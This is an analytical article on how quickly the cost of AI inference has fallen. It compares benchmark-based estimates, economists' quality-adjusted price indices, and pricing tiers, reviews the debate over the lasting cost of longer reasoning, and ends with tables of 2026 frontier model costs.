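- GPQA Diamond: 1.43 for hardware × 3.2 for algorithms × 1.15 for competition = 5.3
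- AIME practice papers: 1.43 for hardware × 3.3 for algorithms × 2.5 for competition = 11.7

Algorithmic progress is estimated at about threefold a year on both benchmarks, but the estimate for competition is much less stable. The confidence intervals for open-weight models and for all models overlap heavily, so competition may have had no effect on these prices, or a larger effect than estimated.

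The split matters for predictions because lower margins can reduce prices only once. A provider that keeps 85% of its inference revenue after serving costs could cut its prices by a factor of 6.7 before selling at a loss. After that, prices can keep falling only if costs do. In an earlier analysis, *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues argue that competition probably explains much of the fastest price falls, those of 100-fold a year or more, which would mean that those rates can't last.

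The threefold figure depends heavily on which models go into the regression. If it includes every open-weight model rather than only the best-value ones, the GPQA Diamond result after adjusting for hardware is 0.85, with an interval from 0.43 to 1.70. Taken literally, 0.85 means that algorithms got slightly worse, which seems very unlikely. A better explanation is that many developers were trying to build models that were fast or good at something else, which GPQA Diamond doesn't measure. The threefold rate describes progress in the most efficient models available, and many models improved much more slowly.

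The earlier analysis's estimates also depend heavily on the method. It used a single set of prices from mid-2025 and a different benchmark, the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro. A regression across open-weight models gave a 3- to 4-fold fall in price a year, while tracking the cheapest open-weight model in each of three score ranges gave a 7- to 28-fold fall a year, averaging about 12-fold. Input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices, so work that requires a lot of writing or reasoning may have become cheaper more slowly than work that mostly involves reading.

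The hardware estimate is also uncertain. A general trend of 30% a year doesn't capture how much a particular workload gains from a new chip, such as the 12-fold gain that Quilici and colleagues found on long coding sessions. Part of that gain came from calculating at lower precision. Gundlach and colleagues would count such savings as algorithmic, but they depend on chips that can calculate quickly at that precision, so the boundary between hardware and algorithmic gains is somewhat arbitrary.

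### Why an earlier estimate reached 900-fold a year

Readers may have seen much higher figures than these. Epoch AI's first large study of the question, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, March 2025), covered six benchmarks. It found that the price of reaching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. For example, the price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year.

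The top of that range rests on very little data. Epoch AI's table of prices allows the rates to be recalculated, and the 900-fold figure matches the trend for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond. Only four models define that trend:

| Model | Date | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $7.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | $6.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | $2.19 |
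| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 |

The line through these points falls about 53-fold in seven months, which would be roughly 900-fold over a full year if the trend continued. Most of the drop comes from the last model, Phi 4, a small open-weight model from Microsoft. Without it, the price would have fallen about 3.4-fold in four months. The slowest trend, 9-fold a year, is for a basic programming test and rests on six models over 18 months.

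The 2025 study also measured the price per token rather than the cost per question, so it did not account for any rise in the number of tokens models use. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their estimates are lower. Their data also start later, which excludes any unusually rapid price falls in 2023, and include nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

It is unclear how much the first of these reasons matters for the period the 2025 study covered. In a passage quoted by the blog Simian Words, Epoch AI reported that evaluation costs had fallen about as fast as token prices. Few models wrote long reasoning before late 2024, so the two measures had less room to differ than they do now, when they can differ a great deal in either direction.

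Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models at a score of roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach that score. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million. Each token cost around three times as much, but the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to fivefold in a year. The article concludes that the cost of a given level of performance generally falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. It also concludes that the 2025 study is not ideal evidence, because it leaves out reasoning models and is probably unusually vulnerable to developers tuning their models to benchmarks.

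### Coding tasks and recent releases

WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, tests some of what exams leave out. A model gets up to five attempts at writing code for each task, seeing the results after each one. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about $0.60 per task. By August 2025, Llama 3.3 70B could match its score for about $0.0014 per task, around 430 times cheaper.

Across all scores on WeirdML, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months, or fell about 64-fold a year. The estimate depends heavily on how one fits the trend line. An ordinary regression, which treats all the scatter as error in the costs, gives a halving time of 2.37 months, or about 33-fold a year. Treating all the scatter as error in the dates gives 1.67 months, or about 146-fold a year. A second coding benchmark, Aider Polyglot, gives halving times between 1.03 and 2.43 months,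 but its record covers only about a year and lacks results for many small models.

The WeirdML costs, even for older models, also come from runs in the summer of 2025. This makes little difference for closed models, which seldom change price after release. But hosts of open-weight models may have cut their prices since launch, and using the newer prices would make the fall look earlier and steeper than it was. The data support the claim that the price of coding fell at least as fast as the price of answering exam questions, but the 64-fold rate is less certain than Epoch AI's 13-fold rate.

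Prices were still falling sharply in 2026. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* measures performance with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests and gives the most weight to multi-step tasks. A score that cost $1.22 per task in February 2026 cost $0.022 in August, a 56-fold fall in under six months. This is an extreme case, since the same article puts the cost of a given level of performance at about a thirtieth of what it was a year earlier.

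The article also describes a project at CatalystNeuro, a software company that works with neuroscientists. The company wanted a model to read about 10,000 papers and check whether each had reused a shared dataset. This would have cost several thousand dollars at March prices. By August it cost a little over a hundred, so the company could check all the papers instead of a sample.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra, which had been setting benchmark records as recently as September, at about 15% of the cost per task. Sol's posted prices are a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's $10 and $50 per million tokens. Lower prices alone would have cut the cost per task to 20%, so the drop to 15% suggests that Sol also used fewer tokens or a cheaper mix of them.

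That is an 85% fall within a few months, faster than the 66% a quarter that Roodman and Bye found for new capabilities. But it is a single pair of models, and people are more likely to hear about such pairs when the drop is large. Even so, a company that postponed a large job from September to late November could have had it done at the same average performance for about a seventh of the price.

### The cheapest model that passes

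All these studies use the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score. This is reasonable for judging who can afford a capability, because a user can choose that model even if most customers don't. But it understates the price if the model reached the score by luck.

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the score from a single run has a standard error of about three percentage points. A cheap model that would average 72% over a very large set of similar questions has roughly a one in six chance of scoring 75% or more on GPQA Diamond. If ten such models are tested and their scores vary independently, the chance that at least one reaches 75% is more than 80%. The price record would then show that 75% had become cheaper, although no cheap model could reliably achieve it. This becomes more likely as developers release more small models.

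Running the test repeatedly reduces the problem, and Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. But scores still depend on the test conditions. Anthropic reported 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take three points. A study with a threshold of 60% would include the model only if it used Anthropic's result.

Users also often need one model to do several things well. If the cheapest model that passes a science test differs from the cheapest that passes a coding test, someone who needs both skills in one model may have to use a third that costs more than either. Separate price records for each test can't show how quickly models that pass both get cheaper.

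### Tuning to benchmarks

Developers know which benchmarks customers and competitors watch, and they can train models on similar questions. Test questions can also end up in the training data (contamination). In both cases, a small model may match a large one on the test but not elsewhere. The measured price then falls faster than the price of the skill the test is meant to measure.

The evidence suggests this problem is real, but its size is unknown. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. When Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, removed benchmarks flagged for contamination, the ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated yearly price change moved by 0.49 log points, a factor of about 1.6.

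In Epoch AI's data, the price of a fixed level of performance fell 16- to 19-fold for mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold for games. This gap might be another sign of tuning. Developers put great effort into mathematics, where a computer can often check the answers, and probably much less into chess puzzles. If this explains the gap, the figure for games may be a better guide to ordinary work. But the price for games could also have fallen more slowly for other reasons, such as games requiring a kind of reasoning that small models do poorly.

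Researchers could test for tuning by giving old and new models with equal scores a set of tasks that no developer had seen. If the cheap new models did as well as the expensive old ones, the price fall would be real for that kind of work. If they did worse, researchers could look for the cheapest model that matches the old ones on the unseen tasks and use its price to recalculate the fall.

### Work that benchmarks leave out

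Even a perfectly fair benchmark covers only part of the cost of a job. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, a reader named Mira argues that open-ended work also involves retries, software to guide the model, and a person who approves the result. Mira expects the total cost to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

When people have to check the output, the total cost of a job falls more slowly than the price of inference. Suppose a job costs $10 in inference and $5 in human checking. If inference becomes 13 times cheaper in a year, the total falls from $15 to $5.77, or by a factor of 2.6. After another year at the same rate, inference is 169 times cheaper than at the start, but the total is $5.06, about a third of the original. Further falls in the price of inference can save at most another 6 cents per job.

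A cheaper model can raise the total cost if its mistakes are harder to spot. In the same example, a model that cut the inference bill from $10 to $1 but tripled the checking time would bring the total to $16. The benchmark figures are therefore most useful for jobs where a computer can check the result cheaply, or where an occasional mistake does little harm. Inference makes up most of the bill for those jobs, so the total cost falls almost as fast as the price of inference.

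## What economists' price indices show

The studies that found AI prices falling 13-fold a year track whichever model is cheapest at a given score. Economists who compile inflation statistics try to measure the average price change across everything on sale. Their methods give much slower declines for AI. The most detailed estimate is a fall of about 40% a year, compared with 92% for a 13-fold decline.

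### Matched models and hedonic adjustment

A price index has to separate changes in price from changes in what the customer gets. The simplest way is a matched-model index, which follows the same products over time and ignores any product sold in only one of the periods being compared. The United States uses this method for its import and export prices, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hedonic Adjustment for Import and Export Computer Price Indexes*. The method works badly when most improvements come in new products.

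Suppose the only AI model on the market in January is model A, which costs $4 per million tokens. In February, model B launches at the same price and scores one point higher on a capability scale. The matched-model index compares prices only for models sold in both months. Only A qualifies, and its price did not change, so the index shows no change even though customers can now buy a better model for the same price.

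A hedonic index is meant to capture that gain by estimating what buyers pay for quality. Suppose that, across a wider range of models, one extra point of capability normally doubles the price. Adjusted to A's quality, B then costs $2. The average adjusted price in February is the geometric mean of $4 and $2, or $2.83, so the hedonic index falls by 29%.

Statisticians have long adjusted computer prices for changes in quality. In an example from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a computer sells for $1,199 in two successive months, but its memory rises from 6 to 8 gigabytes. A regression estimates that each gigabyte is worth $14.74, so the index falls about 2.5%. The adjustment is much larger in an example from the Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions about Hedonic Quality Adjustment in the CPI*, where a $1,250 plasma television replaces a much smaller $250 set. The regression estimates that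 the plasma set would have cost $1,345 in the previous period, so the index falls 7.1% instead of rising 400%.

The choice of method affects national statistics. In *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) found that software made an unprecedented contribution to US core inflation between November 2025 and March 2026. Zhu cites their work as evidence that official software price indices are barely adjusted for quality.

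### A quality-adjusted index for AI

Zhu built both kinds of index from 21,024 posted prices, covering 3,208 models and 86 providers between February 2024 and August 2026. Most of the prices come from old copies of Artificial Analysis pages in the Internet Archive.

To measure quality, Zhu used 4,605 scores from 782 models on 64 benchmarks. No benchmark covers every model, so Zhu fitted one capability scale to all the scores:

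logit(score) = a × (θ − d) + error

Here θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Ten benchmarks with results for both older and newer models, including GPQA Diamond, link the two ends of the scale. A second regression then gives the hedonic index:

log(price) = α + β × θ + month effect + error

The coefficient β measures how much price rises with capability, and the month effects show how the price of a fixed level of capability changed from month to month. Zhu re-estimated this regression in overlapping 13-month windows because β changed over time.

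In the November 2026 version of the study, which measures price changes from January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 7% a year (0.07 log points). The hedonic index fell by 40% a year (0.51 log points), with a 95% interval from 10% to 59% (0.11 to 0.89 log points). A fall of x log points is a percentage fall of 1 − e^(−x).

The hedonic index fell entirely because models got better; the average posted price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year. Half of the decline happened in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano first appeared in the data. The prices of models already on sale barely changed in those months.

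The hedonic index did not fall from January to July 2026, although the interval allows for a modest fall or rise. An average over hundreds of listings can stay level while the lowest cost of reaching one score falls sharply, as in the 56-fold drop that CatalystNeuro reported for February to August 2026. The measured rate of decline also depends on the dates chosen, because the data contain so few large steps. Starting one month later, in February 2025, lowers the rate from 40% to 35% a year.

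Zhu's first version, with data up to August 2026, gave a faster hedonic price decline of 0.73 log points (52%) a year. August was the only month whose prices Zhu took from live web pages. Of the 295 listings in July's data, 286 disappeared in August, and 233 of August's 242 listings were new. But among the 203 models with prices in both months, the median price change was zero, so the apparent fall in August came from the change of source. Zhu dropped August after seeing its effect on the result. Researchers normally try to avoid doing this, but Zhu's reason is convincing.

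### Same ranking, different rate

If developers train newer models on a benchmark's questions, those models should score higher on it than their results on other benchmarks predict. Zhu planned to test for this by comparing models released before and after each benchmark. That was impossible for seven of the ten linking benchmarks, because nearly all the models were newer than the benchmark. Zhu instead compared models from different years, allowing for their overall capability. On six of the nine benchmarks with enough data, results still differed between older and newer models. Training on the questions would explain this, but so might other differences between the models. One of the six is GPQA Diamond, which Roodman also used, as did Gundlach and colleagues.

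Zhu then rebuilt the capability scale without the six benchmarks. The ranking of models was almost identical, with a correlation of 0.998, but the estimated price decline was slower. The table gives the results for three ways of handling error in the capability estimates.

| Treatment of the capability estimates | Yearly fall with all ten linking benchmarks | Yearly fall without the six |
|---|---|---|
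| Random draws from each model's plausible range (Zhu's planned method) | 40% (10% to 59%) | 29% (19% rise to 55% fall) |
| Uncertain estimates moved towards the average | 53% (35% to 66%) | 30% (0% to 51%) |
| Estimates taken as exact | 59% (45% to 70%) | 32% (4% to 51%) |

The rate can change while the ranking stays the same because a hedonic index also uses the distances between models. In the two-model market, suppose one point of capability raised the price by 41% instead of doubling it. B would still rank above A, but the index would fall by 16% instead of 29%. Similarly, in Zhu's data, removing the six benchmarks roughly halved the price difference associated with a given gain in capability when Zhu treated the estimates as exact.

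The size of the effect is uncertain. Removing the benchmarks slows the decline by 0.51 log points a year if the estimates are exact, but by 0.17 with the planned method, with an interval that includes zero. The first version put the slowdown at 0.49. Zhu doesn't know which treatment is correct, so a range of roughly 30% to 60% a year is a fairer summary of the central estimates than 40% alone.

### No clear trend per completed task

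To estimate the cost per task, Zhu multiplied each model's price by the output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests and ran the hedonic regression again. The central estimates from three versions ranged from a fall of 38% a year to a rise of 120% a year, and all three were too imprecise to show whether the cost was falling or rising.

The study's main weakness is its token counts, which Artificial Analysis measured only once, in July or August 2026. Zhu had to apply them to earlier months. In the first version, Zhu concluded that the price per task had stopped falling, but withdrew that result in November. The study therefore doesn't establish whether the quality-adjusted price per task fell.

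### Cheap models and flagships

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, asks whether prices fall at different speeds in different parts of the market. Du's benchmark is a price that halves every two years, based on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

The main data are 62 prices from June 2020 to March 2026, which Du collected from company price lists, OpenRouter and industry reports. Du divided them into three tiers by input price per million tokens and market position, then fitted an exponential curve to each tier:

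price = P₀ × e^(−λt)

where P₀ is the starting price, t is time in years and λ is the rate of decline. The price halves every ln(2)/λ years.

| Tier | Input price | Prices in the fit | Time to halve | Yearly fall | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Under $0.50 | 23 | 1.10 years | 47% | 19% |
| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 25 | 1.55 years | 36% | 31% |
| Flagship | Over $5 | 12 | 3.59 years | 18% | 3% |

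The flagship curve explains almost none of the variation, so Du concludes that flagship prices do not decline exponentially. The other two curves do not fit closely either.

Du does not apply the tiers' price limits consistently. The example of a mid-tier price decline starts with GPT-4 at $30, although the definition of the flagship tier lists GPT-4 as a flagship. Moving a few such models between tiers could change the results considerably. Defining the tiers by price alone would create a different problem, because a flagship whose price fell below $5 would move to another tier, and the measured flagship price could never fall below that limit.

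Du attributes the flagship pattern to a premium for reasoning models, whose prices average 31.5 times those of other models. This figure is the mean of four quarterly ratios: 83.3, 18.8, 0.51 and 23.4. The first compares OpenAI's o1-preview at $15 with non-reasoning models averaging $0.18, so it partly reflects the price gap between a flagship and small, cheap models. The geometric mean, which is less affected by one extreme ratio, is about 12.

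The ratio of 0.51 comes from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that cost $0.55 when other models averaged $1.07. Du takes this as evidence that the premium reflects market power, not cost. R1's price shows that a company could sell reasoning tokens cheaply, but we can't tell from it how much of o1's price came from larger margins at OpenAI and how much from higher serving costs.

More recent price lists fit the general pattern better than they fit any particular curve. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported in August 2026 that prices at three leading labs kept falling in the low and middle tiers, while flagship prices held steady or fell more slowly. Anthropic and OpenAI cut their top prices by 20% in November, which was small compared with the fall in the price of a fixed level of performance.

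Du's headline figure is a 600-fold fall in price, from $60 for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, or about fourfold a year. This figure overstates the typical fall in posted prices because it compares the most expensive model of 2020 with one of the cheapest of 2025, but it understates the fall at constant quality because Gemini 2.0 Flash is far more capable than GPT-3.

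### Why the rates differ so much

Converting the estimates to the same units makes the disagreement easier to see.

| What the rate measures | Source | Yearly fall | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per token of the same models over time | Zhu | 7% | 1.07 |
| Price per token of flagship models | Du | 18% | 1.2 |
| Average price per token at constant capability | Zhu | 40% | 1.7 |
| Price per token of economy models | Du | 47% | 1.9 |
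| Cost of a benchmark score, best-value models | Gundlach and colleagues | 80–90% | 5–10 |
| Lowest cost per question at a given score | Roodman and Bye | 92% | 13 |

Part of the gap comes from comparing an average with a minimum. Suppose a model C, only as capable as A, joins the two-model market in March at $0.40. The lowest price for A's level of capability falls by 90%, from $4 to $0.40. The hedonic index falls by only 48%, because A and B are still on sale at $4 and count as much as C. The matched-model index again shows no change.

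That cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest tokens, and their price fell by far less than 13-fold. The lowest price per token fell by 37% a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and by 57%, or 2.3-fold, among models above the 75th percentile.

Another part of the gap comes from token use, because a per-token index leaves out the saving when a newer model, such as GPT-5.2, needs far fewer tokens to reach the same score. Zhu's per-task data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study, so they cannot show how much of the gap this explains.

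The age of the capability also matters, because prices fall fastest for scores that models have just reached. Zhu's thresholds stay at January 2025 capability levels, while Roodman and Bye combine newly reached scores with older ones.

Zhu's main index also gives every listing equal weight, including models that few people use. For 56 models with 2025 usage data from OpenRouter, the hedonic price fell about 7-fold in a year with equal weights and about 22-fold when Zhu weighted models by tokens used. The intervals are wide (5- to 58-fold for the weighted figure), and the sample covers one marketplace in one year. Still, the result suggests that prices may have fallen much faster for heavily used models than for the average listing.

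Nobody has yet measured how much each of these differences contributes. Doing so would require monthly prices and token counts for the same models, and preferably usage figures.

### Which rate applies to which user

The rates for a fixed benchmark score are the right ones for people who need a particular capability and will switch to whichever model provides it most cheaply. In the earlier example of a $1,000 task and a $1 budget, they would wait 2.7 years if prices fell 13-fold a year, not the 13.5 years implied by Zhu's 40% yearly fall.

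The 40% figure is more useful for describing the whole market. A statistical agency could use it to estimate how much of a change in AI spending reflects a change in the amount and quality of AI customers bought. The agency would need usage data to do this well, because an index that weights every listing equally may differ greatly from one based on what people buy.

Customers who always want the newest flagship benefit much less from falling prices. In Du's data, posted flagship prices appear to have no steady downward trend.

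The matched-model rate applies to customers who cannot easily change models. A hospital that has tested and approved one model for a medical task might have to repeat the tests before switching. If the price of its model fell by 7% a year, the hospital would still pay about 70% of the original price after five years, even if much cheaper models could do the same work.

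## What the newest level of performance costs

The cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year on the three benchmarks that Gundlach and colleagues studied, even as the price of reaching a fixed score fell. Over the 19 months of their data, those yearly rates compound to between about 6-fold and nearly 100-fold.

The direction of this trend is more certain than its speed. A model counts as a record-holder only if it beats every earlier model, and only seven did on GPQA Diamond and five each on the AIME practice papers and SWE-bench Verified. With so few, one unusually expensive record-holder can change the estimated rate a great deal.

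Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of time and cost on scores using only the record-holders. On GPQA Diamond, cost seemed to explain none of the progress. On the AIME exams, more expensive record-holders scored lower than the time trend predicted, which is hard to believe as a general rule. The likely problem is that record-holders became more expensive over time, and there are too few of them to separate the two effects.

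### Progress on a fixed budget

A larger sample gives a better idea of how much progress depends on higher spending. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast scores rose each year among the best-value models from their price analysis, then repeated the estimate with the cost of running the benchmark held constant. The table converts their results into the score a newer model would reach one year after a model that scored 50%.

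| Benchmark | Score after a year, ignoring cost | Score after a year, at constant cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 79% | 66% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75% | 71% |
| AIME practice papers | 93% | 90% |

Holding cost constant removes about half of the yearly progress on GPQA Diamond, a fifth on SWE-bench Verified and 15% on the AIME papers, measured on the regression's logit scale. The SWE-bench figure is weak because it is based on 13 models.

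In charts of the best score available under a price cap, progress on GPQA Diamond levelled off. On the AIME papers, a model that cost $0.10 to run reached about the same score as a $1.00 model had three months earlier. A mathematics user with a tenth of the budget was therefore about three months behind, at least during that period.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that mathematics and coding gained more from reinforcement learning, a training method that does not directly raise the cost of inference. Another possible reason is that GPQA Diamond requires a lot of scientific knowledge, and small, cheap models can store fewer facts. The regression can't test either explanation. It also can't show that higher spending caused the extra progress, because expensive models may also have been better trained.

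### The early case of o3

In December 2024, OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o3, which scored about 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. Running o3 at high effort cost OpenAI about $3,000 per puzzle, according to Gundlach and colleagues.

Fourteen months later, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to that test, at $0.96 per task, as DeepLearning.AI's *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports. A model that does this well on the harder test can very probably match o3's score on the original for about a dollar or less per task. The cost of that score would then have fallen roughly 3,000-fold, much faster than the cost of a fixed benchmark score falls on average.

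The comparison is extreme because OpenAI was trying to set a record and had little reason to economise, and developers then had more than a year to improve their models on such puzzles. Still, it shows that a very high launch cost is a poor predictor of what the same result will cost a year later.

### Whether the cost of longer reasoning persists

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that much of the recent progress in AI carries a lasting cost. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Ord finds that RL makes a model somewhat better even if its reasoning stays the same length, but that most of the improvement comes from teaching the model to make good use of much longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in his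 example.

For the first reasoning models, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the cost of training. The models' longer reasoning made an answer cost about 30 times as much.

A developer can spread the cost of training over more answers, but not the cost of generating each answer. Suppose a developer spends an extra $100 million on training and then answers 10 billion requests. The training adds one cent to the cost of each request, and would add less if there were more requests. If the developer instead gets the improvement by using 30 times as many tokens per request, a request that used to cost one cent costs 30 cents, however many requests there are.

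Ord expects this burden to grow because RL is an inefficient way to use more computing. In OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, 100 times as much inference raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL training.

Developers could afford such increases while RL was a tiny part of the cost of training. But by July 2025, xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggested that RL used as much computing as all the earlier training. Ord concludes that cheap gains from RL are nearly over, which leaves longer reasoning as the main way to get better results from more computing.

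Jean-Stanislas Denain replied for Epoch AI in February 2026 that the cost per use is real but may not last. His main evidence is the FrontierMath comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5.2 described earlier, in which the cost of reaching the same score fell about threefold in eight months.

Denain also gives a hypothetical task that costs $50,000 to do with the first AI capable of it. If the price falls tenfold a year, the task costs $500 after two years. If the price falls fivefold a year, the lower end of Denain's range, the task still costs $2,000 by then.

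Denain doubts Ord's estimate for RL as well. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axis of its charts, so Ord had to infer the scale from a few points. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it cost so little. Denain cites a study of RL methods in which the same increase in computing raised scores more than twice as much with one method as with another, although the study was done at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3.

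Denain agrees that when a model can already solve a task by reasoning for longer, paying for that reasoning is often more efficient than doing more RL. He also agrees that harder tasks often need more steps, and that a developer can't spread the cost of those steps across users. And he agrees that prices may start to fall more slowly, because very small models may never become good general agents.

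Ord accepts that RL improves models at a fixed length of reasoning and that it has been worth the cost to developers so far. In a February 2026 comment in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he added that the gains from longer reasoning will soon start to shrink too. If he is right, frontier costs can't keep multiplying for long, because developers will get too little in return.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how long "persistent" is, and the fixed-budget results allow a rough estimate. At constant cost, scores on the AIME practice papers improved fast enough to go from 20% to 80% in about 15 months. So an improvement that took 100 times as much inference at one date would have cost nothing extra a little over a year later. On GPQA Diamond, the same improvement at constant cost would take about four years. Denain's view fits mathematics well, while Ord's fits science questions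 better. Neither rate of improvement helps someone who always needs the newest model, because that person pays again for each new record.

Some releases in 2026 also count against Ord's view that longer reasoning is the main way left to improve performance. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored much higher than its predecessor while using about the same number of tokens. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra, and its token prices were 20% lower. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the new model does better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Anthropic's Fable models showed the opposite pattern.

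### The best models in late 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the index in November 2026 and cost $26.54 per task, more than any other model in its comparison group, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The costs for Google's models come from Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Those for Claude Opus 5.5 come from Artificial Analysis (2026), which launched version 5 of the index in October. The "max" and "xhigh" (extra high) settings allow the most reasoning.

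| Model and effort setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 65 | $26.54 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | 62 | $5 or less (estimate) |
| Gemini 4 Neon, xhigh | 61 | $6.44 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 60 | $7.76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 59 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, max | 57 | about $0.94 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 43 | $1.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 |

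The estimate for GPT-6.2 Astra assumes that it uses no more tokens than GPT-6 Astra did. Its prices are 20% lower, which would then cut the cost from $6.24 to about $5, and its larger discount on cached input would lower it further. The figure for GPT-6.2 Sol is 15% of GPT-6 Astra's cost, the ratio reported in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

Claude Fable 5.2 scores eight points higher than GPT-6.2 Sol and costs 28 times as much. If the price of Fable's score fell at a steady 13-fold a year, someone who can pay only Sol's $0.94 would wait about 16 months for it. The wait would be about 11 months if the price fell quickly at first and then slowed, as Roodman and Bye found for new capabilities.

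Token use explains why Fable 5.2 costs so much. It generated 275 million output tokens on the whole index, five times as many as GPT-6 Astra, and took an average of 44 minutes per task. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cost $13.04 per task in October. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much even though Anthropic cut its token prices by 20%, so at the old prices it would have cost about two and a half times as much as Fable 5.1.

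A model that costs more and scores higher overall isn't necessarily better at every kind of work. On Artificial Analysis' separate index for coding agents, Gemini 4 Neon scored 59 at $6.86 per task. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored 58, at $12.61 and $15.47, so a programmer choosing by this index would have no reason to pay for Fable.

### High and low effort

Users can avoid part of the frontier cost by lowering the effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives the results for all five of that model's settings:

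| Effort | Score | Output tokens for the whole index | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |

Going from high to max adds two points and more than doubles the tokens and the time, while going from low to medium adds nine points for less than twice the tokens. A user who can accept a result slightly below the best therefore saves much more than the headline cost suggests.

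Claude Fable 5.1 followed a similar pattern in September. Artificial Analysis (2026), using an older version of the index, measured a score of 66 at maximum effort, for $3.76 per task, and 65 at the next setting down, for $2.72. Lowering the effort setting may save less money with Fable 5.2. The French trade publication LeMagIT, in *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026), finds that the model is worth using only at high effort and is less efficient at medium and low.

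Running a flagship model at lower effort is often worse than switching to a cheaper model. GPT-6.2 Sol at full effort costs about as much as Claude Opus 5.5 at low effort, but it scores 57 to Opus's 35.

The cost of reaching a frontier score can fall quickly. Gemini 4 Neon came out three weeks after Gemini 4 Carbon. At high effort, one step below its top setting, Neon matches Carbon for less than half of what Carbon costs at standard prices. But Google launched Carbon with a 50% discount, so customers who could get the discount may have saved very little by switching.

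### How steadily the frontier cost rises

Fable 5.2's $26.54 per task is about eight times the $3.25 that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported for Claude Fable 5 in June, but most of the difference comes from changes to the test. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task in September. After the October update to the index, it cost $6.24, even though the model and its prices had not changed, because the new index contained harder and longer tasks.

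A fairer method is to compare models only within the same version of the index and then multiply the ratios. In September, Fable 5.1 cost 1.2 times as much as Fable 5. On the October version, Fable 5.2 cost 2.04 times as much as Fable 5.1, so it cost about 2.4 times as much as Fable 5. The table applies this method to each model that led the index on its own between June and November. The July figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026).

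| Leading model | Month in 2026 | Cost per task (Fable 5 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 0.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 0.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 2.4 |

The links are approximate because different tests suit different models. For example, Artificial Analysis's *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) puts GPT-6 Astra's cost at about 40% of Fable 5.1's, but the figure was 48% on the October version.

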